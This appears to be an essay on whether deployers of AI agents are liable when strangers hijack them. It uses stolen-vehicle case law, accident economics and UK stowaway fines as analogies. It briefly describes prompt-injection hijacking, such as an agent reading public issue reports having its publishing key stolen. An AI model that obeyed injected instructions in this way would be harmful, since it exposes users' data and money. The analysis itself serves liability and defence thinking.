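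California also had a case about an ordinance, *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Mrs Stanley parked on a San Francisco street and left the key in the lock, against the municipal code, and a thief drove her car into a motorcyclist. The Supreme Court of California ruled for her and her husband. The code said that a breach should have no bearing on civil claims, and the court held that an owner's ordinary duty of care did not extend to protecting people from a thief's bad driving. Ten years later, the same court reached the opposite result in *Hergenrether v. East*, citing what it called special circumstances. Workers had left a partly loaded two-ton truck overnight, with the key inside, in a part of town where many people were drunk or had little respect for the law. Such a truck is hard to drive safely and does more damage than a car when it crashes.

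In *Topp v London Country Bus (South West) Ltd* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that a bus company owed no duty to a cyclist killed by someone who had stolen its minibus. A driver had left the bus in a lay-by in Epsom at about 2.35 pm, unlocked and with the key in the ignition. The colleague who should have taken it over eight minutes later was ill, and the depot knew the bus was still there but did nothing. Shortly before 11.15 pm someone took it, and minutes later ran over and killed Jacqueline Topp, who was cycling home from work. Her husband's lawyer argued that a bus left ready to drive outside a pub was a special danger. The judges rejected this because no evidence connected the thief with the pub or showed that its customers were especially likely to steal vehicles. They also could not distinguish the case from one in 1986, in which the bus company owed no duty after a thief took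 a bus from an open station in Northampton where some 35 stood ready to drive away.

English courts had not always agreed, so an owner's position was less certain than *Topp* alone suggests. Commercial Motor's *Key decision for LT* (1982) reports that London Transport lost an appeal over a stolen bus and had to pay £562 for damage to a journalist's car, although it did not have to fit locks to every bus.

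In *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled, by seven judges to two, that a garage was not liable for an injury to a passenger in a car stolen from it. One night in 2006, two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana went looking for valuables in unlocked cars and found one at the garage with its keys in the ashtray. The 16-year-old, who had no licence, drove off and crashed, and his 15-year-old passenger suffered a catastrophic brain injury. A jury had put 37% of the responsibility on the garage, 30% on the driver's mother, who had supplied some of the alcohol, 23% on the driver and 10% on the passenger. The majority held that the owner should have foreseen a theft, but that there was no evidence he should have foreseen unsafe driving, for instance because young people were likely to be the thieves. Justice Karakatsanis wrote, in a passage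 quoted by Canadian Lawyer, that assuming every unlocked car creates such a risk "would extend tort liability too far".

Careless owners mostly win these cases unless the victim can show that the owner broke a safety rule or that the vehicle was unusually dangerous or tempting. A safety rule helps the victim a great deal because the court no longer has to decide for itself how likely a theft was. A law against leaving an agent's control page open to the internet could help victims in the same way.

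More recently, American cities have sued the carmakers Kia and Hyundai for selling cars without immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key. In November 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the cities' claims but did not decide whether the companies were liable. A win for the cities would matter more to developers of agents than to deployers, because a car without an immobiliser is easy to steal even if its owner locks it.

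### The argument for a deployer's duty

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that courts can largely deal with agents under existing principles, because problems such as uncertain causation already arise in medical malpractice. Under those principles, the case for a deployer's duty has four premises, each open to a serious objection: the deployer created the opening, exploitation was foreseeable, the deployer had control, and a precaution carried little burden.

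A deployer who lets strangers write to an agent with access to private data creates a new way in. The deployer can reply that it only failed to protect people, because the weakness is in the model, which the developer built, and the exploiter chose to use it. The comparison in *Tindall* answers much of this. If Cline had never set an agent to read the public's problem reports, the exploiter could not have stolen its publishing key that way. But the same reasoning would have made the bus company liable, since no thief could have killed Mrs Topp with one of its minibuses if it had never run any, and the company won. The victim therefore has to show that the deployer created the opening and that someone was likely enough to use it.

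General warnings are limited evidence that a deployer should be liable for a hijacking. It is common knowledge that thieves take unlocked cars, but that did not make the garage liable in *Rankin*. A deployer can argue that the public warnings about hijacking did not show how often an agent like theirs would meet a competent attacker. Lord Reid's "very likely" standard is also hard to meet. An agent with the 31% yearly risk calculated earlier is more likely than not to go a year without being hijacked.

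The victim's best reply is to point to what this deployer knew. Nobody told Littlewoods about the intruders, but Adnan Khan told Cline exactly how a stranger could take over its agent. The second step in *Rankin* is also easier to prove with agents. A teenager who steals a car usually wants to drive it, and any injury is an accident. Someone who hijacks an agent usually wants to steal or damage something, so if the hijacking was likely, harm was too. Foreseeability is a strong premise against a business in Cline's position but a weaker one against most private users.

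*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) challenges the premise about control. It argues that no user, developer, deployer or third party has complete control over what an agent does, partly because of hijacking, and that this may leave a "responsibility gap" in which nobody answers for the harm. But courts have not required complete control. The officers in *Dorset Yacht* could not steer the stolen yacht, but they could have stayed awake. Similarly, a deployer can limit an agent's access or switch it off.

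Even so, control alone is a weak basis for a duty. Mrs Tindall's lawyers argued that anyone who controls a source of danger must protect the people it threatens, but the judges found no clear authority for such a broad principle. Control is more useful for deciding what a deployer should have done once a duty exists on another ground. It also helps identify claims that should fail, such as one against a deployer who lost control of an agent through Moltbook's database.

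The last premise is that the deployer could easily have prevented the harm. Deployers can fairly object that small precautions add up, and that having a person approve every action is burdensome. Lord Griffiths refused to require a guard on every empty building for much the same reason. But victims do not need to demand constant oversight, since Cline took only 30 minutes to shut down its vulnerable workflow once it decided to act.

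The more difficult objection is that English courts consider the burden of a precaution mainly when they ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and they ask that only if the defendant owed a duty. The driver in *Topp* could easily have taken the key with him, but the company still owed no duty. An American court that follows the third Restatement would find it easier to take a small burden into account, because it would usually assume a duty and then weigh the burden of the precaution against the risk. But that assumption applies to physical harm, which exploited agents seldom cause.

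The four premises do not address the kind of loss. A stolen bus injures people and smashes cars, whereas a hijacked agent is more likely to empty an account or leak private messages. The judges in *Tindall* stated the general duty in terms of physical harm, and Lord Reid called economic loss "a different matter". Courts are readier to award compensation for purely financial loss if the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. That may help a customer whose money the agent was handling, but it does little for a stranger whose details were in the mailbox.

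Two of the three judges in *Topp* doubted that the bus company had a close enough connection with Mrs Topp, even though she was killed on the road. Victims of an agent can partly answer that doubt, because a deployer can often find out beforehand whose money and messages the agent can reach, while a bus company can't find out which cyclists a stolen bus might hit. This is a good reason to recognise a duty, but English judges extend negligence in small steps from decided cases, and the nearest ones mostly reject a duty.

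### Bus, employee or dangerous animal

Like the minibus, an agent left running is a capable machine that its owner has left where a stranger can use it. But anyone with a GitHub account could write to Cline's agent, whereas only someone in Epsom that night could take the minibus. The owner of a stolen bus also finds out because the bus is gone, while a hijacked agent may keep doing its normal work.

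The precautions also differ, because taking the key out of a parked bus does not interfere with anyone's use of it, whereas an agent works while its deployer is away and often has to read strangers' messages to do so. The comparison works best for a forgotten agent, which is no more use to its deployer than the minibus was to its owner that evening, and is just as easy to make safe.

A comparison with employees would favour victims more, because an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work even if the employer was careful. Krook points out that an AI agent acts on its user's behalf, much as an estate agent acts for a landlord. But an employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. Even if courts overlooked this, a hijacked agent is more like a clerk who pays a forged invoice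 in good faith than a clerk who steals. A deployer also usually cannot retrain the model, whereas an employer can teach the clerk to recognise the forgery next time.

The law on dangerous animals is stricter. In England, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful they were, while the keeper of an ordinary dog is generally liable without fault only if they knew of the trait that made it dangerous. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* is less useful to victims of exploitation, because a stranger's deliberate act is generally a defence. Agents resemble animals in that training makes them safer but not fully predictable, so deployers have to rely on external restrictions. But the danger from an agent, unlike the danger from a tiger, depends largely on its permissions. A model that can only label problem reports is nearly harmless, but the same model is much more dangerous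 when it can publish software. A rule that classified agents by model, as the law classifies animals by species, would treat both cases alike.

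## How different liability rules change what an owner does

Whether a court treats an agent like a bus or like a tiger decides who pays after an attack. It also affects what deployers do beforehand, since people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. Economists who study accident law judge a rule mainly by that effect. They prefer the rule that minimizes the combined cost of prevention and the harm that still happens. This test ignores some things courts care about, such as fairness to the victim, but it can compare rules as different as a fine and a duty of care.

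### An invented example

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a business runs an agent that, without safeguards, has a 4% chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm to strangers. Containing the agent by isolating it and narrowing its permissions costs $3,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. Having a person approve every act costs $30,000 and cuts it to 0.2%.

| Option | Yearly cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
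|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left open | $0 | 4% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Contained | $3,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Human approval | $30,000 | 0.2% | $1,000 | $31,000 |

Containment is the best option because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm for $3,000. Moving from containment to approval would prevent another $4,000 but cost another $27,000. So the best option still leaves some harm, about one incident a year for every hundred contained agents.

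The table's figures hold only if an exploiter who fails against this agent gives up. In practice, the exploiter may attack someone else instead. If half of the prevented harm falls on other victims, containment saves $7,500, which is still more than it costs. It stops being worthwhile once that share reaches four-fifths.

### Who should take the precaution

Courts sometimes define carelessness in a similar way. In January 1944, the Anna C, a barge carrying flour, was tied up at a Manhattan pier. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours when a tug's crew and some helpers retied its lines. The barge then broke loose, hit another ship and sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < PL.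 He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

By this test, a deployer who leaves the agent open is careless and one who contains it is not. But the test has to compare each precaution with the next cheapest one. Otherwise, human approval would seem to pass if it cost only $15,000, because it would prevent $19,000 of the harm an open agent causes. It would still be a waste, since containment prevents most of that harm for a fifth of the price.

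Hand's test applies to one party at a time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in a 1970 book on the costs of accidents, was more interested in finding the party who could avoid the harm most cheaply, now called the cheapest cost avoider. For an agent that its deployer has forgotten, that party is the deployer, who can switch it off for nothing. For a flaw in the agent software, it is usually the developer. If a developer could build in the same containment for $100 a copy, a rule that made each deployer spend $3,000 on it would waste $2,900 per agent.

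The exploiter could avoid the harm even more easily, by not attacking, but is often anonymous, abroad or penniless. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argue that the law can leave third parties alone if the wrongdoer is easy to find and able to pay, and if everyone involved can divide responsibility by contract. If either condition fails, they think liability is worth considering for a third party who can detect or deter the wrongdoing, or whose activity causes unavoidable harm. Both conditions usually fail with agents, because exploiters hide and victims are often strangers to the deployer.

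Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to legal rules that penalise private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who won't approve false accounts is a typical gatekeeper. A deployer fits the description imperfectly, because an accountant knows the client, while a deployer may not learn of the exploiter until the money has gone. However, a deployer can refuse cooperation in advance by limiting what the agent can do for anyone.

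Lichtman and Posner mainly wanted to make internet providers liable for computer viruses, but they also considered firms whose servers outsiders can easily take over. They thought such firms were usually easy to identify, and able to pay because each contributes only a little to the total loss. The main obstacle was that suing them one by one would cost more than it recovered. That reasoning applies to an attack that takes small amounts through thousands of agents, but not to one that does $500,000 of harm through a single agent.

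### Deployers who cannot pay or are never found

Strict liability works well if the deployer can pay and victims can always trace the harm to it. The deployer then bears the totals in the table, so it chooses containment. The court only has to measure the harm. It doesn't need to know what containment costs or how well it works, which the deployer can find out more easily.

Now suppose the deployer has only $100,000. A $500,000 judgment would cost it only $100,000, because it can't lose more than it has. Leaving the agent open costs it 4% of $100,000, or $4,000 a year. Containment costs it $3,000 plus 1% of $100,000, which is also $4,000. The deployer therefore gains nothing from containment, even though containment would save other people $15,000 a year. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) proved in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that under strict liability, injurers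 with few enough assets take no care at all, and that above that point they take more care the more they have to lose.

Untraced incidents further weaken the deployer's incentive to contain the agent. If victims can trace only half of incidents to the deployer, the open agent costs it $2,000 a year and the contained one $3,500, so it leaves the agent open. In general, this deployer will contain the agent only if its assets, multiplied by the share of incidents that victims trace, exceed $100,000. A business that could pay the full $500,000 would contain the agent as long as victims traced more than one incident in five.

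*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates defendants who cannot pay from those who escape detection, two problems that economists long treated as one. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The standard remedy for poor detection is to raise damages in proportion, so if victims trace half of incidents, damages of $500,000 should double to $1 million. That works against a large company but has no effect on a deployer with $100,000, who cannot pay even the original sum.

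A fine for the unsafe set-up can help in both cases. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit among the factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation. Suppose an authority fines deployers $20,000 for an unsecured agent and inspects one in ten each year. The expected fine of $2,000 raises the cost of leaving the agent open from $2,000 to $4,000, so the deployer now prefers containment at $3,500. The authority can impose the fine without waiting for an attack or tracing one, and the deployer can afford to pay it. Britain similarly penalises failure to secure lorries against stowaways.

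Without liability for harm, the fine would not be enough to make the deployer contain the agent, because leaving it open would cost $2,000 in expected fines and containment would cost $3,000. The authority would need to raise the fine above $30,000 or inspect more often. It would also have to define what counts as an unsecured agent and find a way to detect one. An inspector could easily find a control page on the open internet, but would have difficulty detecting excessive permissions on someone's laptop from outside.

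### Why negligence can work where strict liability fails

Under negligence, a deployer who takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that still occurs. If the court sets the standard at containment, a deployer who contains its agent pays only $3,000 a year. The following table compares the two rules. It omits human approval, which costs the deployer at least $30,000 in every case.

| Deployer's situation | Strict liability: open | Strict liability: contained | Negligence: open | Negligence: contained |
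|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always traced | $20,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| Has $100,000, always traced | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Has $100,000, traced half the time | $2,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| The same, with the fine | $4,000 | $3,500 | $4,000 | $3,000 |

The second row shows the advantage of a negligence rule. Under strict liability, care only lowers the chance of having to pay, while under negligence it removes the liability altogether. If victims can always trace the deployer, a deployer with more than $75,000 will contain the agent under negligence, compared with $100,000 under strict liability. But negligence also fails in the third row, where only the fine restores the incentive to contain the agent.

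This ranking depends on Shavell's assumption that precautions take effort but do not use up money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if precautions cost money. One reason is that a nearly insolvent deployer might otherwise lose the money it spends on safety to victims, so the precaution effectively costs it less. In the example, this only lowers the threshold under strict liability from $100,000 to $99,000, and negligence still ranks higher. The effect would be larger if the precaution used up much of what the deployer owned.

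Negligence also requires more from the court, which has to know what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. That is hard with agents because hijacking rates vary so much. In this example, a standard that is too lax does more damage than one that is too strict. If a court wrongly required human approval of every act, a deployer able to pay damages would not spend $30,000 on it. It would contain the agent and accept liability for the remaining harm, at a total of $8,000, as it would under strict liability. If the court wrongly decided that a password was enough, the deployer would leave the agent open.

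### Whether to run the agent at all

A liability rule can also affect whether a deployer runs an agent at all. The number of agents in use, which economists call the activity level, affects the total harm as much as the care taken with each one. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of a motorist. A court will ask whether the motorist was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on other people. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives the two rules create for both care and activity level.

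Suppose the agent is worth $6,000 a year to the business but costs society $8,000 even when contained, so the business should not run it. Under strict liability, a business that can pay faces the full $8,000 and gives up the agent. Under negligence, it pays $3,000 for containment, owes nothing more, and keeps the agent running. Negligence causes this error only for agents worth between $3,000 and $8,000 to their deployers. An agent that saves a company an employee's salary is worth running under either rule.

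The error is much larger for the deployer with $100,000 whom victims trace half the time. It leaves its agent open, which costs it $2,000 but costs society $20,000, so it will run an agent worth as little as $2,001. The fine corrects the lack of care but not the excessive use, because the deployer still pays only $3,500 of the $8,000 once the agent is contained.

Scholars disagree about whether people should bear the cost of wrongs that strangers commit through their activity. Lichtman and Posner think they sometimes should, and compare it to making a retailer pay for accidents during deliveries, so that prices rise and deliveries fall. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, assumes the opposite about internet providers, whose liability is meant to prevent misconduct, not to shrink the internet. For agents, the answer should depend on whether the exploiter would have robbed the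 same victims some other way. If so, the agent added little to the harm and there is no reason to discourage its use. If the exploiter could have reached those victims only through the agent, the harm is partly a cost of running agents.

Courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to a widely used technology, because they generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) criticises this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Common activities can do more harm in total than rare ones, so it is odd to exempt an activity from strict liability because many people do it.

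### When insurance helps

Insurance can make up for a deployer's lack of money, but the deployers who most need it have little reason to buy it. If a deployer with $100,000 insured itself against a $500,000 loss, four-fifths of the premium would go toward covering the $400,000 that it could not have paid anyway. It might still buy insurance out of fear of losing everything, but on average it would lose money.

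The law could make insurance compulsory, if insurers were willing to cover agents. The result would depend on whether the insurer could check that an agent was contained. If it could, and charged only for expected claims, the premium would be $20,000 a year for an open agent and $5,000 for a contained one. Including the cost of containment, the deployer would then face the same $20,000 and $8,000 as a rich company and would choose containment. It would also give up an agent worth less than $8,000, which neither negligence nor the fine would make it do.

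If the insurer could not check whether deployers contained their agents, it would have to charge everyone the same. A fully insured deployer would then save $3,000 by skipping containment and lose nothing if the agent did harm. The insurer would expect this and charge $20,000. The deployer would have been more careful without insurance, with its own $100,000 at stake, at least under negligence. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also found that paying the premium leaves a person with less to lose, so even partial cover can weaken their incentive to take care if a judgment would bankrupt them anyway.

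Insurers find it easier to verify equipment than behaviour. An insurer could probably confirm that an agent runs on an isolated machine and cannot make payments above a set limit. It would have more trouble telling whether an employee reads approval requests or just clicks through them. Compulsory insurance would therefore be better suited to enforcing containment than to enforcing human oversight.

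Requiring insurance for the full harm would also exclude some people who ought to be allowed to run an agent. Someone with $4,000 in savings might get $10,000 worth of convenience from an agent each year. That benefit exceeds the full cost to society, but the person cannot pay a $5,000 premium because the convenience brings in no money. Shavell therefore concludes that the best compulsory cover may be less than the full harm. The problem is smaller for businesses, which can often borrow against the income an activity will bring. Requiring deployers to own a minimum amount of assets instead would exclude even more people, including some who could easily pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case.

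Businesses can also deliberately keep too little money to pay damages. Lichtman and Posner describe taxi firms that set up each cab as a separate company, and they urge courts to be sceptical of owners who arrange their affairs to avoid responsibility. A deployer could do the same by placing its agent in a subsidiary that holds only a few thousand dollars. Making the parent company liable would remove the advantage.

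### Over-blocking and concealment

Heavy liability can also make people too cautious. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using its network to swap songs through Napster. Yale blocked Napster immediately. Hamdani uses the case to show why a third party may block too much. Yale stood to lose the lawsuit, while its students bore most of the harm from the block, including the loss of any lawful uses.

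Unlike Yale, a deployer gets most of the benefit of its own agent, so it will be reluctant to give that up. But it may ignore the interests of honest strangers who want to reach the agent. Suppose the 1% risk that remains after containment comes entirely from strangers' messages, and the deployer could remove it by refusing them all. This would cost the deployer $2,000 in lost business and the honest senders $6,000. Under strict liability, a deployer that can pay damages will refuse the messages, because doing so saves it $5,000 in expected damages. Society then loses $8,000 to prevent $5,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, a deployer that has contained its agent owes nothing, so it keeps accepting the messages.

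Hamdani's remedies include negligence and a lower penalty under strict liability. In the example, damages of $150,000 would lead the deployer to contain the agent but keep accepting strangers' messages. Containment would still save $4,500 in liability and cost $3,000, while refusing the messages would save only $1,500 and cost $2,000. But victims would recover less than a third of their losses, and a legislator would need to know all these figures to choose the right amount. Lower penalties also fail if the third party loses nothing by blocking, as was arguably true of Yale, because even a small liability then makes blocking worthwhile.

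Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses benefit people who do not pay them. A busy restaurant brings customers to the shops next door, yet nobody suggests relaxing the health code for restaurants for that reason. Lichtman and Posner would keep the liability and subsidise the useful activity. This is reasonable for internet access, which governments can subsidise. A subsidy for answering strangers' emails is harder to imagine, so for agents the better protection against over-blocking is a standard of care that a deployer can meet without shutting people out.

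Liability also gives deployers a reason not to keep evidence. Suppose a free log of everything the agent reads would let victims trace all incidents instead of half. Under strict liability, keeping the log would double expected damages from $2,500 to $5,000 a year for a deployer that has contained its agent and can pay. Under negligence, the same deployer would want the log because it could help prove that the agent was contained. A careless deployer would not want one under either rule.

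One solution is to reduce liability for deployers who cooperate. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, examined American rules that treat companies whose employees break the law more leniently if they have a compliance programme or report the offence. In the example, cutting damages by slightly more than half for deployers who keep logs and hand them over would make it worthwhile to keep them, and containment would still be worthwhile. But deployers may do little more than what earns the discount. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and a log that nobody reads would earn the discount without stopping an attack.

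There is evidence that companies conceal information after ordinary cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed US security teams, lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often direct the response to a breach because they may be able to keep its findings out of court. Judges have been sceptical of such claims to confidentiality, and lawyers have responded by restricting investigators further. Baker (2022) said on *The Cyberlaw Podcast* that, as a result, nobody writes a forensic report for many breaches. The companies then find it harder to learn how the attackers got in. Woods told The Stack that the practice is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less.

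## Fines on carriers for stowaways and undocumented passengers

Carrier sanctions are fines on transport companies that bring people into a country they don't have permission to enter. Some of these people board openly as passengers but lack the right documents, while others are stowaways who climb into an unwatched lorry. Fining the owner of a poorly secured lorry is much like fining the deployer of a poorly secured agent, since in both cases a stranger has used someone else's property for an unauthorised purpose. Britain has had a scheme for lorries since 2000, so there is some evidence of whether such fines reduce this exploitation.

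### Airlines

EU Directive 2001/51/EC requires member states to penalise carriers that bring in passengers from outside the EU without the necessary travel documents. Each state can set a maximum fine of at least €5,000 per passenger, a minimum fine of at least €3,000 per passenger, or a maximum fine of at least €500,000 per infringement, regardless of the number of passengers. The carrier must also take the passenger back or pay for the return journey. Britain charges air, rail and sea carriers in a similar way (UK Visas and Immigration, *Document checks and charges for carriers*, 2007).

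In the United States, section 273 of the Immigration and Nationality Act sets a fine of $3,000 per undocumented passenger, which the government raises with inflation. The government can reduce or waive the fine if the airline screened its passengers properly. An airline that signs an agreement with the government can also have its fines cut by a quarter or a half if few enough of its passengers arrive undocumented, whereas the British discounts for lorries depend on following a procedure.

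Airlines are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, because they can prevent the breach by refusing to let the passenger board. They also have a strong reason to refuse too many people. Suppose an airline earns €100 on each ticket and faces a €5,000 fine for each undocumented passenger it carries. If 40 passengers have papers that look slightly odd and one of them is undocumented, carrying them all earns the airline €4,000 and results in a €5,000 fine. The airline does better to refuse all 40, unless it owes compensation to the other 39.

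Refugees bear much of this burden. Someone fleeing a government often can't get a passport from it, and few countries issue visas to people who want to claim asylum. A check-in clerk has no way to judge whether a passenger is in danger. The EU directive preserves states' obligations to refugees, and France waives the fine if it admits a passenger to claim asylum and the claim is not clearly unfounded. But the clerk has to decide whether to let the passenger board before knowing if France will waive the fine. The Refugee Council, a British charity, argued in 2008 that Britain's controls abroad stop refugees without anyone considering their need for protection.

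The number of refused boardings is poor evidence that the fines work. It includes refugees and passengers with genuine papers as well as people who had no right to travel. It can also count the same person several times, and it does not show who later travelled by another route. A high number could mean that airlines are preventing a lot of unlawful entry or that they are turning away many people who should have been allowed to fly.

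The British lorry scheme is a more useful comparison for deployers than fines on airlines. Stowaways use a lorry without the owner's consent, often when it is parked or moving slowly in a queue, whereas an airline meets its passengers and agrees to carry them.

### The first lorry scheme and the Roth judgment

The Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 originally set a fixed penalty of £2,000 for each stowaway, and the lorry's owner, hirer and driver were all liable for it. They could avoid paying by proving that they had acted under duress, or that they had no reason to suspect a stowaway and had been operating an effective system for keeping people out. Officials decided whether the proof was good enough, and could hold the lorry if they doubted that anyone would pay.

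Hauliers and drivers challenged the scheme in *International Transport Roth GmbH v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2002). The Court of Appeal held, by two judges to one, that the scheme breached their rights to a fair trial and to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. A driver who had missed one check owed as much as one who had left the doors open, and no court could reduce the amount. The carrier also had to prove its innocence. Lord Justice Laws dissented because he considered the scheme civil rather than criminal and thought Parliament should have more freedom to design it.

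Later that year, Parliament made £2,000 the maximum fine, required officials to follow a code of practice when setting the amount, and let carriers appeal to a court. *Roth* was about fairness, so it does not show whether the fixed fines had reduced the number of stowaways.

The effective-system defence remained available, and *Clandestine entrants*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that it could cancel a penalty entirely. The defence made the scheme work much like a negligence rule, except that carriers had to prove they had taken care. The scheme worked this way, at least on paper, until 2023.

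### The 2023 reform

In 2022 the government decided that the fines were too low to change behaviour. The Home Office's *Consultation document* (2022) reported 3,145 incidents of people hiding in vehicles in the year to March 2021 and 3,838 the following year. The Home Office inferred that drivers were not securing their vehicles. That inference was weak, because there was less traffic in the first year, which included the worst of the pandemic. The increase could have come from more lorries or better searches.

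The new rules took effect on 13 February 2023. According to the Home Office's *Equality impact assessment*, the aim was to increase the proportion of carriers who met the security standards. The reform changed three things:

- The maximum penalty for carrying a stowaway rose from £2,000 to £10,000 for each responsible person, with a starting point of £6,000 for a first incident.
- Duress became the only complete defence, so an effective system could only reduce the amount.
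- Officials could fine the driver and the owner of an unsecured goods vehicle up to £6,000 each, even if nobody was hiding in it.

The last is the kind of fine for unsafe set-ups discussed earlier. The starting point is £1,500 for a first incident, £3,000 for a second and £6,000 after that.

The required precautions are simple but repetitive. The Home Office's *How to secure your vehicle when travelling to the United Kingdom* tells drivers to watch the loading, padlock the doors and, on a soft-sided lorry, thread a cord through the cover and seal it. After every stop, they must pull on the locks, look for cuts in the roof, check the axles and break the seal to inspect the load. They must repeat these checks before the British checkpoint and record them on a checklist.

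A haulier can halve its starting penalty by joining an accreditation scheme. The Home Office's *Civil penalty accreditation scheme* requires it to supply locks and checklists, train drivers and test them on the training, and review completed checklists within 30 days. An owner who was not on the journey can get another 50% off by showing that it complied with the regulations. The Home Office's *Level of penalty* (2023) gives the example of eight stowaways who enter a lorry through a cut in the roof, which the driver has not checked. The driver owes £48,000. An accredited owner that met its own obligations owes nothing in its own right, while an equally careful owner outside the scheme owes £24,000. In either case, the owner is still jointly liable with the driver for the driver's £48,000.

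Accredited owners could therefore already have their penalty reduced to zero in 2023, but drivers could not benefit from their employer's accreditation. Backhouse Jones' *Border Force fines reduced to zero for accredited, compliant hauliers* (2026) reports that this changed on 1 January 2026, after successful legal challenges and pressure from the industry. The penalty can now be zero for both the haulier and the driver if the haulier is accredited and both complied fully. Everyone else still risks a fine of up to £10,000 per stowaway, as Smith (2026) writes for the Road Haulage Association in *Home Office rules offer route to £0 clandestine fines*.

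The change restores much of the old defence for accredited companies. It does little for private motorists, who can also be fined, because only hauliers and coach companies can be accredited. A family with a stowaway in its camper van can take every precaution and still owe £3,000, unless officials use their discretion or the family can show that it can't afford to pay. A rule that freed only certified companies from liability for their agents would have the same flaw, because private deployers could not qualify.

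### Whether the number of stowaways fell

Britain checks lorries before they leave northern France, at Calais, Dunkirk and the Channel Tunnel terminal at Coquelles. In *An inspection of the Border Force operation to deter and detect clandestine entrants*, the chief inspector of borders, Bolt (2025), reports that detections there fell from over 56,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 in 2024. If the fines caused that fall, they worked very well. The following table compares the detections with the number of penalties for carrying stowaways. The penalty figures are those a minister gave to Parliament, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Clandestine Entrant Civil Penalty Scheme* (2025).

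| Year | Detections at the French ports | Stowaway penalties | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over 56,000 | 3,029 | Inspectors date a halt in fines to July; France clears the Calais migrant camp in October |
| 2017 | Over 28,000 (year to March 2018) | 1,700 | |
| 2018 | Roughly stable | 1,584 | Small boats start to arrive late in the year |
| 2019 | Roughly stable | 6,136 | Officials work through a backlog of cases |
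| 2020 | No comparable figure | 8,002 | The pandemic reduces ferry traffic; small boats become the main route |
| 2021 | No comparable figure | 3,961 | |
| 2022 | No comparable figure | 3,618 | Small-boat arrivals peak at 20,301 in one quarter |
| 2023 | No comparable figure | 1,939 | Higher fines begin in February; 761 further penalties for unsecured lorries |
| 2024 | About 5,000 | 2,164 | 3,257 further penalties for unsecured lorries |

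More than half of the fall had happened by the year to March 2018, when officials were issuing few fines or none. Inspectors who examined the system in the first half of 2018 found that officials had imposed no penalties since July 2016, and called it "broken". But the minister's figures include 1,700 penalties for 2017. The two sources may have used different dates for the same penalties, but this isn't an obvious explanation, because the minister's totals for 2022 and 2023 closely match the inspectors' counts by date of imposition. Even on the minister's figures, the number of penalties fell by 44% between 2016 and 2017.

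The threat of a fine may still have deterred carelessness during the halt. Drivers may not have known about the halt, they were still legally liable, and many received penalties later. By early 2019 almost 5,000 cases were waiting for a decision, and some were nearly three years old when inspectors visited that year. But the same threat existed in early 2016, when detections were very high, so it does not explain why detections fell so sharply afterwards.

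The number of stowaways did not clearly fall after fines resumed, either. Penalties almost quadrupled in 2019, while detections at the ports stayed roughly stable and the number of people found inside Britain after arriving hidden in a lorry rose by a third. Penalties rose again in 2020, but their effect can't be separated from that of the pandemic.

#### Fences, the camp and the pandemic

The clearing of the Calais camp best fits the timing of the first fall in detections. French authorities dismantled the camp in October 2016, and monthly detections dropped sharply afterwards. Thousands of people had been living near the port and could try to board lorries night after night. The figures count attempts, so one person caught ten times could appear ten times. Moving that person away from Calais would remove all ten detections, even if drivers secured their lorries no differently.

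Fencing also helped. After attempts surged in 2014 and 2015, Britain and France paid for many miles of fences along the approach roads and for better searches inside the ports. Inspectors accepted in 2019 that these measures had reduced the number of people reaching the checkpoints, but they could not separate the effect from that of clearing the camp. The pandemic reduced lorry traffic in 2020, but it can't explain the earlier fall or the low figure in 2024.

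The effect of the 2023 reform is also hard to identify. Officers' reports of lorries carrying stowaways fell from 359 in March 2022 to 103 in July 2023, but most of that period was before the reform. They then rose to 349 in November 2023 and fell again to 112 in August 2024. Managers of the penalty team told inspectors that hauliers' security had improved. That may be true, since the new fines gave hauliers a strong reason to buy locks, but the managers gave no figures for how many lorries were secure before and after the reform.

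The best evidence that the scheme affects precautions is older and indirect. An inspection in 2015 and 2016 found that officials penalised or prosecuted British drivers less often than foreign ones, which suggested that British drivers knew the rules better and took more care. But British drivers may also have used different routes or parked in safer places.

#### Displacement to small boats

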